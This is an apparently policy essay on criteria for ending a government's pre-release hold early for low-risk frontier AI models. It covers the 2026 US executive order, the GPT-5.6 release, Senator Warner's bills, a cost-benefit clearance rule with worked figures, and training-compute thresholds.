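# Criteria for clearing a low-risk frontier AI model before its pre-release hold ends

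## Pre-release holds and what early clearance would change

A frontier AI model is one that can do a wide variety of tasks and that matches or exceeds the abilities of today's most advanced models, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a Washington policy institute. This definition is typical. It is also relative, so a model can drop off the frontier when a competitor releases a better one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind lead the field in the United States. Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft also build frontier models, as do Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

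Developers make a frontier AI model by training, an automated process that adjusts a vast set of numbers (the model's parameters, or weights) until the system performs well. Because nobody programs the model's abilities directly, even the developer has to test a new model to find out what it can do. The tests that matter here look for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone build a biological weapon. Evaluators use prompts, software tools and sometimes further training to bring out a model's full ability, a process called elicitation. A low score can mean either a weak model or weak elicitation. Evaluators also test the safeguards (refusals, filters and account checks) that keep users from accessing any dangerous abilities the model has.

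Developers do most of this testing themselves. Governments also take part through specialist bodies, chiefly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US Commerce Department and the AI Security Institute (AISI) in Britain. Their access has mostly depended on agreements with developers. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes earlier deals under which OpenAI and Anthropic gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency, access to major new models before and after public release. Those deals did not cover other frontier developers or provide for publishing the results.

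A hold gives a government a fixed period to examine a model before release and, unlike access alone, requires the developer to wait, either by law or by agreement. The wait lets officials look for dangerous abilities early enough for the developer to strengthen its safeguards and for the people who run hospitals, banks and power grids to patch the weaknesses that the model is good at finding. Both jobs are harder after release, and if the developer has published the weights for download, nobody can recall the model.

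The wait also has drawbacks, which apply to harmless models as much as to dangerous ones. Under early clearance, the government would end the hold before its full term for a model it judges low-risk. In practice this would need some form of triage, a quick first sorting of submitted models into those cleared early and those sent on to full review, the complete government evaluation. Triage could result in a false clearance, which allows the early release of a model that full review would have found too dangerous to release as planned, or an unnecessary hold, which delays a harmless model. No government appears to have published criteria for early clearance, so anyone drafting them has to start from rules written for other purposes.

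### Executive Order 14409

The American rule is an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Political infighting over how restrictive and mandatory the testing should be had delayed the order for weeks, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

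In Section 3 of the order, which contains the part relevant to holds, the president gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to build two things, in consultation with several other offices. One is a classified benchmarking process that measures the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models and sets the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The Director of the NSA makes that determination in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and others. The order tests only for cyber ability, so read literally, it would not cover a model that was mediocre at hacking but gave real help with a biological weapon.

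The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development meets the designation. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". It can also work with officials to choose those partners, who get early access so they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

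The period lasts up to 30 days and precedes the model's release to trusted partners; public release may come later still. The Congressional Research Service shortens the clause to "a window of 30 days", which omits both that 30 days is a maximum and that the period ends with the release to trusted partners. Nothing in the text prevents officials from finishing with a model on the fourth day, so they need no special power to end the period early, and the order contains no provision for doing so. It also contains no criteria for deciding whether a model can be cleared that soon.

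The order also bars anyone from reading section 3 as authority to create a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. Both sides of the later argument have relied on this clause. It is narrower than a ban on licensing because it leaves officials' other legal powers unchanged. Another clause provides that the order creates no enforceable rights, so a developer convinced that its model is harmless could not use the order to have a court make the government act faster.

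The Congressional Research Service also noted that the order does not define a covered frontier model and that it relies on existing appropriations, which leaves the resources for building the benchmark unclear. The service warned that the voluntary structure could miss risks if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short. The concern about short reviews applies directly to early clearance, which deliberately shortens them.

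Officials finished the framework on time or close to it. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that a White House official confirmed to the network on 3 August that the framework was final but gave no details of its contents. Most of the public details come from unnamed people with knowledge of White House meetings held the next day. They told Axios, for its *Scoop* on the framework, that it covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, doesn't clearly define either phrase, and excludes open models. During a 30-day government review, the model would sit in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees could use it and detailed logs of who did. Officials from across the administration would take part, with no single office in charge. The administration also encouraged companies to submit versions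 as close as possible to the one they mean to release.

This last request affects how much a hold delays release. If a developer could submit an early version and keep working, the 30 days would overlap with work it had to do anyway, and ending the hold early would bring little benefit. With a nearly finished model, the developer has much less work left and spends more of the hold waiting.

On 4 August, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia and four Democratic colleagues wrote to the administration to complain of opaque standards for judging a model's national security risk, according to *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Sen. Mark Warner's office, 2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported some weeks later that the White House still had not released its testing framework, and Conner's *The Many Open Questions*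 (2026) reported the same on 13 October.

The developments reported since then concern a separate agreement. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reported that on 29 September the president and a group of technology executives signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely and leaves open the possibility of making its steps law later. On 3 December the chairs of the administration's AI task force and company leaders set deadlines for four goals of a nonbinding accord with the frontier developers, apparently the Joint Commitment. Companies are to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Neither report mentions any change to the 30-day period or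 any way to shorten it.

### The release of GPT-5.6

The closest thing to an early clearance so far predates the framework. In late June 2026, the White House offices for cybersecurity and science policy asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of partners. Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. A source told Axios that the government stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability, a reference to Anthropic's Mythos, whose hacking ability had alarmed officials that spring. The source said the administration wanted to be sure that companies had adequate safeguards for models that powerful.

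OpenAI reluctantly complied and opened a limited preview on 26 June. Accounts differ on how tightly the government controlled access. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) likewise reports that customers first needed government clearance. In its own announcement, quoted by the Center for American Progress, OpenAI said more mildly that it had shared the partners' participation with the government.

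The wait ended within two weeks. On 8 July, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cited a source saying the administration had approved a broad launch, and OpenAI released the model to the public the next day. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval*, called it the first US frontier model cleared through a government access process. A White House official rejected that description, telling Axios that "No such permission is required or granted." The official added that companies alone decide when and how widely to release, and that any testing is voluntary.

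The Center for American Progress thinks the official's account is false. It argues that no developer could treat a government request as optional after the Commerce Department used export controls, two weeks before the preview, to force Anthropic to withdraw two of its models. The argument is plausible, but it rests on an inference about OpenAI's motives, and Axios's source said the company had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic's withdrawal. However willing OpenAI was, this was a hold by agreement, because no statute required the company to wait. The dispute therefore matters less than it seems to for someone writing a clearance rule.

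The reasons the hold ended matter more, and very little about them is public. CAISI carried out additional testing while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. Altman discussed the model with the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it. Altman later said that OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks, but did not say what they were (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*). Axios and Smillie report no test score, threshold or written reasons. A fair guess is that the safeguards decided it. The government had stepped in because the model was highly capable, and two weeks of testing would not have changed that, but the changes OpenAI made in that time could well have strengthened the safeguards.

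If that guess is right, GPT-5.6 is a poor precedent for clearing low-risk models, because nobody had judged it low-risk. In Axios's account, officials treated the model as dangerous and allowed its release once they were satisfied, which looks more like completing a review than skipping one.

Whether the release came early is just as doubtful. The public launch came thirteen days after the preview, but no fixed term was running, and Altman had told staff beforehand that he hoped for a wide release a "couple of weeks later". The company's dealings with the administration also began before the preview. If they began before Commerce acted against Anthropic on 12 June, they started at least 27 days before the public launch, which is close to the order's full 30 days. The release also departed from the sequence in the order, which gives the government access before trusted partners. CAISI was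 still testing GPT-5.6 while the partners were already using it.

A real early clearance might have let OpenAI release part of the GPT-5.6 family sooner. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) describes three models, with Sol the most powerful, Luna built for speed, and Terra between the two for everyday work. By Smillie's account, the whole family was first restricted to selected partners, and all three models reached the public on the same day. Luna may have been dangerous enough to justify the wait, but if it wasn't, no procedure existed for establishing that and releasing it before Sol.

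### Senator Warner's bills

Warner has put forward two proposals with different waiting periods, and it is easy to run them together. Neither is law.

The earlier one, from July, is the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026). It would require the provider of a frontier model to give the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center access to the model, including its weights, at least 21 days before putting it on the market. Its definition of a frontier model is broader than the executive order's, covering any model that performs highly, or could be modified to do so, at tasks that seriously endanger national security, economic security, or public health or safety. A new board would determine which capabilities meet that description.

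Section 3, which contains the access duty, has no provision for ending the 21 days early and gives officials no decision to make when they end. As the law firm King & Spalding notes, the bill would not require government approval before release or compel a provider to fix what the testers find. The NSA would share security guidance, which the provider would not have to follow. A provider that failed to give access on time would have seven days to withdraw the model and hand over access. After that, it would face a fine of at least $100,000 for each day its model was available without the NSA's guidance. The closest thing in the section to an exemption for harmless models is a procedure for a provider to contest the need to list its model in a public registry. That procedure concerns whether the model belongs in the category at all, and the text does not connect it to the 21 days.

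The later proposal has the longer wait. On 29 September Warner asked the Senate to pass, by unanimous consent, a bill creating an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department that could set enforceable technical standards. Frontier developers would have to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, objected, which blocked the bill. He said it would give the board and the department too much authority, and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges". Roll Call's account of the bill mentions no way to end the 45 days early, but a news summary could easily omit such a clause, so confirming this would require checking the bill's text.

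Both of Warner's proposals set a minimum period, while the executive order sets a maximum. That separates them more than the gap between 21, 30 and 45 days suggests. Under the order, officials can end the period whenever they have seen enough, though they might do so for reasons nobody can examine. They cannot shorten a minimum period unless the legislature has given them that power. A model that evaluators found harmless on the second day of a 45-day hold would still have to wait the other 43. A legislature that wants a mandatory hold but also wants low-risk models to move quickly therefore has to supply both the power to end the period early and the criteria for using it, whereas the executive order needs only the criteria.

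### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

A model under a hold can reach the public in several ways that can look identical to outsiders. Suppose a law sets a 30-day hold, and a developer is ready to submit a model on 1 March.

The model may turn out to be exempt from the law because it is below the threshold that defines a covered model. The developer can then release it on 1 March, and the government may never have looked at it. The exemption shows only that the model is not a covered model.

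Alternatively, the model is covered and the hold begins, but on 6 March the agency decides after a quick examination that the risk is low enough to clear the model without examining it further. This is early clearance, a judgement about a particular model based on less evidence than officials could have gathered.

The agency may instead be busy and reach no decision by 31 March, in which case the developer releases the model because the hold has expired. This doesn't mean the agency has found the model safe, though the company might be tempted to present it that way. Under Warner's July bill, every lawful release of a covered model would happen without a finding of safety, since the bill gives officials no decision to make.

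Evaluators may also complete their planned review and find no reason to object. This is release after full review, and it can happen before the hold's term ends. If the evaluators finish on 20 March, the developer saves eleven days, just as it might have through early clearance, but the release is backed by the evidence of a full review. Determining whether the agency cut its review short therefore requires a record of what it examined and why it stopped, since the hold's end date alone does not show this.

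An agency that wants to learn from its decisions has to distinguish these four routes to release. If an exempt model causes serious harm after release, the threshold may be in the wrong place. If the model had early clearance, the triage criteria may be wrong. If the hold simply expired, the agency may have had too few people, and if the model passed full review, the tests missed something. An agency that records all four as "cleared" cannot tell which part of its process to fix. The categories are easily confused, as with GPT-5.6. Reporters called its release a clearance, the White House said there was nothing to clear, and the public record is at least as consistent with a completed review as with a shortened one.

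Four grounds for early clearance are worth serious examination:

- **Low training compute.** The agency would clear a model whose training used few arithmetic operations (the unit of count is the FLOP), on the theory that ability tends to grow with the amount of computation.
- **No advance over released models.** The agency would clear a model that is no more capable than a reference model, meaning one that is already released and assessed.
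- **Test results below a threshold.** The agency would clear a model that evaluators had tested for dangerous abilities and found to fall short of a capability threshold, a stated level at which stronger safeguards or further review become necessary.
- **Small marginal risk.** The agency would clear a model whose release adds little harm beyond what people could already do with existing models and tools.

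Washington already has tests similar to two of these criteria, but they determine which models are held in the first place. The NSA's classified benchmark is a capability threshold, and a model that falls below it is exempt. The unpublished framework's "state-of-the-art" condition is a rough test of whether a model advances on its rivals, and sources told Axios that many companies with less advanced systems will probably fall outside the framework. A criterion that is good enough for deciding which models to hold may not be good enough for deciding which to clear early, and vice versa. The first decision requires sorting a large number of models with little effort, many of them nowhere near dangerous, while the second requires picking out the safe ones from a group that officials have already marked as worrying.

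## How low a risk is low enough

An agency that reserved early clearance for models with no risk would never clear one. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that "we can never reduce risks to precisely zero". "Low-risk" must therefore mean a risk small enough to accept, and developers' policies do little to define how small that is. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored those policies and found that no developer expresses its risk tolerance as a probability multiplied by a severity. Almost all scored below 10% on defining a tolerance, and the best, Meta, scored 22%. xAI specifies a severity for misuse, a cyberterrorist or mass-destruction attack that kills over 100 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, but a clearance rule also needs a probability.

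### What early clearance gives up

Suppose triage finishes on day 10 of a 30-day hold. Nobody can recover the ten days already spent, so they shouldn't affect the decision. Nor should any danger that full review would have missed, because the public would face it whether the model came out on day 10 or day 30. Early clearance gives up only the chance to catch a problem in the remaining 20 days. No government has published a rule built on this point, but ordinary cost-benefit reasoning supplies one. Clear the model early if

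p × H < C

where p is the probability that the model has a serious problem that triage missed and the rest of the hold would catch, H is the harm that catching it would avert, and C is the cost of the remaining delay. Dividing both sides by H gives the highest probability the agency should tolerate, C/H.

H can be much smaller than the total harm a problem would cause. If evaluators find a flaw on day 25 and the developer can only half fix it, only half the harm counts toward H. Under Warner's July bill, which lets a provider ignore the testers' advice, H would also depend on whether the provider followed that advice.

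A model may have several possible problems, and their expected harms add up. Three unrelated flaws, each with a 0.2% chance of being present and each worth $10 billion to catch, come to $60 million of expected harm. If the remaining delay cost $50 million, each flaw would pass on its own, at $20 million, but the model would fail. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) observes that developers' policies tend to accept or reject risks one at a time, and often omit the criteria for total risk or leave them implicit.

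### A worked example

Suppose, using invented figures, that 20 more days of delay would cost $50 million and that catching a serious problem would avert $10 billion of harm. The tolerable probability is then $50 million divided by $10 billion, or 0.5%.

Now suppose 5% of submitted models have a problem of this kind. Triage catches 90% of the dangerous models and clears 80% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 submissions, 50 are dangerous, and triage clears five of them along with 760 of the 950 harmless models. About 0.65% of the cleared models are therefore dangerous, and the rule fails. If triage catches 95% instead, the share falls to about 0.33% and the rule passes.

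| Per 1,000 submissions | Triage catches 90% | Triage catches 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models cleared | 5 | 2.5 |
| Harmless models cleared | 760 | 760 |
| Dangerous share of cleared models | 0.65% | 0.33% |
| Delay cost saved | $38.3 billion | $38.1 billion |
| Expected harm from false clearances | $50 billion | $25 billion |

The break-even catch rate is about 92.4%. A triage process that most people would call very good can therefore do more harm than having no early clearance, while a slightly better one can be well worth having.

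Triage also leaves 190 harmless models waiting, at a total cost of $9.5 billion. Each unnecessary hold costs $50 million and each false clearance costs $10 billion, so one false clearance costs as much as 200 unnecessary holds. An agency that judged its triage by the overall percentage of correct decisions would count the two errors equally.

The 0.33% is an average, so some of the cleared models may have a much higher chance of a serious problem, perhaps 2%. Keeping one of those models in the hold would avert $200 million of expected harm for $50 million, however safe the others are. If triage produces a graded score, the agency should therefore apply the 0.5% limit to each band of scores separately.

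### How well anyone knows these numbers

The base rate, the share of submitted models that are dangerous, is probably the easiest number to overlook. In the example it was 5%. At 1%, the weaker triage process would pass easily, with about 0.13% of cleared models dangerous. At 20%, the figure would be 3%, and triage would have to catch more than 98% of dangerous models to pass. Below 0.5%, the rule would clear every model without any triage, so the rest of the hold would not be justified.

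Nobody has published the share of models under a hold that are dangerous, and it depends heavily on which models the hold covers. A law that covered every large model would include many harmless ones. The American order covers only models that cross a threshold of hacking ability, so the dangerous share is presumably higher. The same tests could therefore work well under the broader law but badly under the American order.

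The catch rate is also poorly known. Distinguishing a 90% catch rate from a 95% one would require testing triage on many models already known to be dangerous, and few such models exist.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) explains why estimates of harm are so unreliable. There have been few incidents to learn from, so estimates rest mostly on modelling and expert judgement. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which hold the intelligence on attackers and on society's weak points.

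Some evidence suggests that extra days are useful. In Rosen and O'Brien's *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, researcher Theo Bearman says outside evaluators have had trouble reaching firm conclusions in the short time companies gave them. Bearman wants agencies to use the full window, partly so the government can use the model for defence in the meantime.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) presents a model that allows a rough estimate of that defensive benefit. In it, a head start helps only if the chosen defenders finish deploying their protection before the public release and before capable attackers find a substitute for the withheld AI model. In Commey's baseline, those attackers take about 1.05 years on average to find one. If defenders take 30 days on average (an assumption added here for illustration), they have about a 61% chance of finishing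 in time with a 30-day head start, but only 28% with a 10-day one. An agency that cleared an AI model on day 10 because its evaluators had finished could lose much of this benefit without noticing.

More time isn't always worth having, though. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) defines the "value of a month" as the reduction in cumulative hazard, the running total of risk, from one more month of delay. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) calculates a similar value for pauses in developing the whole frontier. In its benchmark, a month's pause at the start reduces cumulative hazard by 0.117, but the value falls over time and turns negative just before month 16, because the model already in use is dangerous and a pause prolongs exposure to it. These numbers don't apply to a hold on one release, but the reasoning does when the new model would replace a riskier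 one. Holding back a version with better safeguards keeps people on the old one, so H for the new version could be below zero.

C looks easier to measure, but public figures for it are also scarce. Anthropic recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei called such delays "costly", but the quoted passage gives no amount. The pause shows that a developer sometimes finds waiting worthwhile even when no law requires it.

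### Hosted models and open weights

Most frontier models run on the developer's own servers, so the developer can tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model if a problem surfaces after release. It can do neither once it has published the weights. Publishing the weights therefore changes H, often by more than any plausible error in the test results would.

Suppose a flaw causes $20 million of harm a day and delaying release costs $50 million. If the developer of a hosted model notices and fixes the flaw after 30 days, the harm totals $600 million and the tolerable probability of the flaw is about 8%. If the developer publishes the weights and the harm continues for 500 days, until defenders have adapted, the total is $10 billion and the tolerable probability is 0.5%. The open-weight model therefore needs to be about 17 times less likely to have the same flaw.

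Hosting doesn't make every harm reversible. The developer can't recover stolen data or take back weapon instructions that someone has already copied. It may also fail to notice the misuse, in which case being able to withdraw the model does little good. Commey's model also allows for one-time losses under hosted access, such as from a break-in at the provider, though its baseline sets them at zero.

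A clearance rule should therefore depend on how the developer will release the model as well as what the model can do. An agency that cleared a hosted version would need to decide again before the developer published the weights. The unpublished American framework reportedly leaves out open models, for which a mistaken release is hardest to correct.

Limited release is a partial solution. During the GPT-5.6 preview, some customers had the model while others waited. A similar arrangement during a hold would reduce both the benefits lost to delay and the number of people who could misuse the model.

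### Very large harms

The tolerable probability shrinks as the possible harm grows. If the harm would be $10 trillion, roughly the scale of a global catastrophe, avoiding a delay that costs $50 million would justify clearance only if the probability of harm were below five in a million. If 5% of models were dangerous, triage could miss no more than about one in 13,000 of them, and no test could credibly demonstrate a miss rate that low. To clear a model when the possible harm is this large, an agency would need some reason, before testing, to think this kind of danger very unlikely, such as the model being clearly weaker than others the public already uses.

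Under the rule, a 1% chance of losing $10 billion counts the same as a 0.01% chance of losing $1 trillion. Some regulators are stricter about large accidents. Koessler and colleagues cite the Dutch nuclear industry, where the permitted yearly probability of an accident falls a hundredfold when deaths rise tenfold. The limit is one in 100,000 for ten deaths and one in ten million for a hundred. If the example used the same ratio, raising the harm from $10 billion to $100 billion would lower the tolerable probability from 0.5% to 0.005%. The simple rule would lower it to 0.05%.

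Extra caution about the most severe harms makes sense because a society can recover from ten medium-sized disasters more easily than from one that destroys the institutions it would use to recover. Estimates are also least reliable for rare, extreme events. But almost any capable model might conceivably contribute to a catastrophe, so a risk limit that tightens steeply enough with severity would rule out early clearance entirely.

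### What delay costs, and who pays

The most sweeping case against delay is that it could lead to deaths. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) points out that about 170,000 people die every day and argues that a sufficiently advanced AI could prevent many of those deaths. In his simplest model, people expect to live another 40 years without superintelligence and about 1,400 years with it, so launching it immediately raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97%. If a 20-day hold delayed the medicine such an AI could provide by even one hour, about 7,000 people would die in that hour, and $50 million would greatly understate the cost of delay.

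The argument has force even for Amodei, who wants AI development to slow down. In an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei writes of a father who died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. But it is a weak argument against a short hold on one model's release. The developer can keep using the model for its own research during the hold, so the next breakthrough needn't be delayed by the same number of days. A low-risk model is also less likely than a record-breaking one to speed up cures. And in many cases Bostrom prefers to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, which is when a hold takes effect.

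Others reject Bostrom's starting point, which is to count only the interests of people now alive and leave future generations for later work. Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, calls the paper's accelerationist position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. A reader in the *optimal timing for superintelligence* discussion on LessWrong objected that people also care about their children's happiness and about the world not ending. The respondent agreed that concern for children favours longer timelines, but noted that concern for ageing parents favours shorter ones.

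Delay can also harm security. Commey argues that withholding a model delays only those who have no other way to get a similar one. If spies and organised criminals can steal or copy an equivalent faster than hospitals can obtain one, restriction gives the attackers an advantage. But this effect is small over a few weeks. With Commey's baseline numbers, a capable attacker has about a 5% chance of finding a substitute within 20 days, and an ordinary defender has about a 4% chance. The objection is much stronger against withholding a model for years.

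Amodei argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and officials who share this worry will see every week of delay as a setback in competition with other countries. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that competition does not always favour speed. In its model of rival states, pausing becomes a country's best response once the risk of catastrophe is high enough. The same result supports clearing models early when they pose hardly any such risk, since a country gains little by holding them back.

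Decision-makers tend to weigh the losses they would bear themselves. A developer bears most of the $50 million cost of a hold but little of the $10 billion in harm. If it expects to pay for 1% of the harm, through lawsuits and lost customers, the probability it will tolerate rises from 0.5% to 50%. An official has the opposite incentive, because a false clearance could end their career, while few people will ever hear about an unnecessary hold.

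The developer's lost revenue is also a poor measure of what society loses. Some of that revenue goes to competitors and some arrives later, so society may lose less than the company says. But the company's accounts leave out what users lose by waiting, which could be a lot for a medical tool. The agency should make its own estimate of C, and should be especially careful with small developers, because a month without revenue could put them out of business.

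### Absolute and relative standards

The clearance rule is a relative standard, because it compares the risk of stopping now with the downsides of going on. Many industries use absolute limits instead. Koessler and colleagues report that American aviation rules limit failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to one per billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators consider the risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

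The two kinds of standard can give very different results. At $10 million a life, the $10 billion in the example is equivalent to a thousand deaths. British regulators treat a yearly probability above one in 10,000 as unacceptable for accidents on that scale in the transport of dangerous goods. The better triage process, which passed the relative test, has a 0.33% chance of a false clearance each time it clears a model. Even with one clearance a year, that is 33 times the British limit.

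An absolute limit works only if the government can refuse a release. If the hold expires automatically, a model that fails the limit on day 10 still comes out on day 30, possibly with the same flaw. The extra 20 days are worth having only if someone can use them to reduce the danger, which is what the relative rule measures. But the relative rule also clears a very dangerous model if nobody could reduce the danger in the time left, because H is then zero. Ending the hold may be right in that case, but the rule's result would be a terrible basis for deciding whether the developer should release the model. A government that can refuse release needs an absolute limit for that decision.

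Some industries combine the two approaches. A risk above an upper limit is unacceptable, and a risk below a lower limit needs no further action. Between the limits, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. An agency could adapt this by clearing a model in the middle band only when the losses from delay would be, say, ten times the expected harm it would avert. In the example, the tolerable probability would fall from 0.5% to 0.05%.

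"Relative" can also mean relative to what people can already do with other models. Koessler and colleagues generally favour measuring the increase in risk as an absolute amount, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. They also warn that the proper baseline is often unclear.

Because risk estimates are so unreliable, Koessler and colleagues recommend that risk limits inform decisions without determining them, and mainly help to set capability thresholds. For early clearance, the agency would use the risk limit to decide how strict its tests should be, then apply the tests to each model, so officials wouldn't have to estimate the harm from scratch every time. Koessler and colleagues also think regulators have more legitimacy than companies to set the acceptable level of risk, because the public bears the harm. Ziosi and colleagues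 note that the Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic aircraft accidents.

### Who has to prove what

When the evidence can't show whether a model's risk is below the tolerable level, the decision depends on who bears the burden of proof. Suppose the evidence puts the probability of a serious problem between 0.2% and 1%, and the tolerable level is 0.5%. If the developer has to prove that the model is low-risk, the hold continues, because the probability could be as high as 1%. The hold ends if the government has to prove that the model isn't low-risk, since the probability could also be as low as 0.2%.

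The developer should probably bear the burden of proof for early clearance. It knows the model best, and a request for an exception to the normal wait is a reasonable time to ask for evidence. If the developer fails to persuade the agency, it only has to wait out the rest of the hold. The case for making the government show danger is stronger for a permanent ban, which would be a much heavier penalty for failing to prove that a model is not dangerous. A hold with a fixed end can use both rules by requiring the developer to justify early release and the government to justify any restriction after the hold ends.

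A developer could present its evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to deploy in a particular setting. Ziosi and colleagues list several governments, companies and researchers who recommend safety cases, but doubt that the method suits a technology that changes so fast. Engineers designed the method for mature systems with well-understood hazards. A safety case can't rule out dangers that nobody has thought of, and a polished one may give officials false confidence.

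Companies also have an incentive to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the figures themselves or require several outside assessors, each estimating only one step of a possible attack. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also argues for relying on verifiable evidence rather than trust in institutions. According to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), September's voluntary accord relies on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Evidence from these could support a request for early clearance, but the agency would still have to test the most important claims.

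The agency should at least tell developers which harms they have to address, since it holds the intelligence about attackers that they would need to estimate H. It should also leave a margin for error. Ziosi and colleagues point out that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires one, to allow for weak elicitation, later gains in ability and safeguards that users get around, but that developers often omit it. Above all, the agency has to publish the standard, because developers that don't know the limit can only guess how much evidence they need to prove that a model falls below it. Conner noted in October that the American government had not done so.

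## Clearing by training compute

Low training compute is the easiest of the four grounds to check, because an agency needs only a few facts about how the developer trained the model and no access to the model itself. Several laws already use compute thresholds to decide which models to regulate. Reusing those thresholds for early clearance would mostly be a mistake, because high compute is a much better reason to examine a model than low compute is to stop examining it.

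### Estimating the figure

For a dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every piece of text, the standard estimate is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. To process one, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more operations per parameter.

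PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* gives an example from the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. Its training compute, calculated as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, is 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the European Union's main threshold of 10^25.

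The other method multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran and the speed they achieved. Another model in the guidelines has only one billion parameters, but its developer trained it for 370,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. That comes to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, almost nine times as much as the larger model used, so a small model can have a high compute figure.

A developer can estimate training compute before there is a model to test, because it has to choose the model's size, data and hardware before training starts. An agency could therefore have the figure before the hold begins. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) says that the companies running the data centres may be able to verify it. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the regimes it compared rely on figures developers report themselves, without this check.

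Errors in compute estimates matter most near the compute threshold. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that the Commission's guidelines require estimates to be accurate within 30%. To be confident that a model is under 10^25 FLOP, an agency would therefore want the developer's estimate to be below about 7.7 × 10^24. Outsiders' estimates are much rougher. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, grades the compute figures in its *AI Models* database as accurate within a factor of 3, 10 or 30. With an error factor of 10, the estimate would have to be below 10^24.

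### The thresholds in law and in proposals

The EU's threshold is still 10^25 FLOP of training compute, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the AI Act as amended to 27 July 2026. Regulators presume that a general-purpose model above this threshold has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk, so its provider has extra duties to assess risks, report incidents and secure the model. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

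A provider can contest the presumption that its model poses systemic risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, it must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold or learning that it will, and it may include "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the provider can argue, for instance, that the model is less capable than the most advanced models. The extra duties apply until the Commission accepts the argument.

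The procedure in Article 52 of the AI Act resembles early clearance because officials release a particular model from a burden based on evidence about it. But the Act has no hold to shorten, and Article 52 doesn't set a deadline for the Commission's answer. A 30-day hold would need such a deadline. The provider also needs evidence other than low compute, since the model was covered because of its high compute.

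California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the line at 10^26 FLOP, ten times higher. Both add a revenue test (more than $500 million a year in California) only to identify "large frontier developers", who have heavier duties such as publishing a safety framework. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares these laws with the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft in Congress that would apply a lower revenue test, $50 million, to every frontier developer. None of the three requires a developer to wait while a government examines its model.

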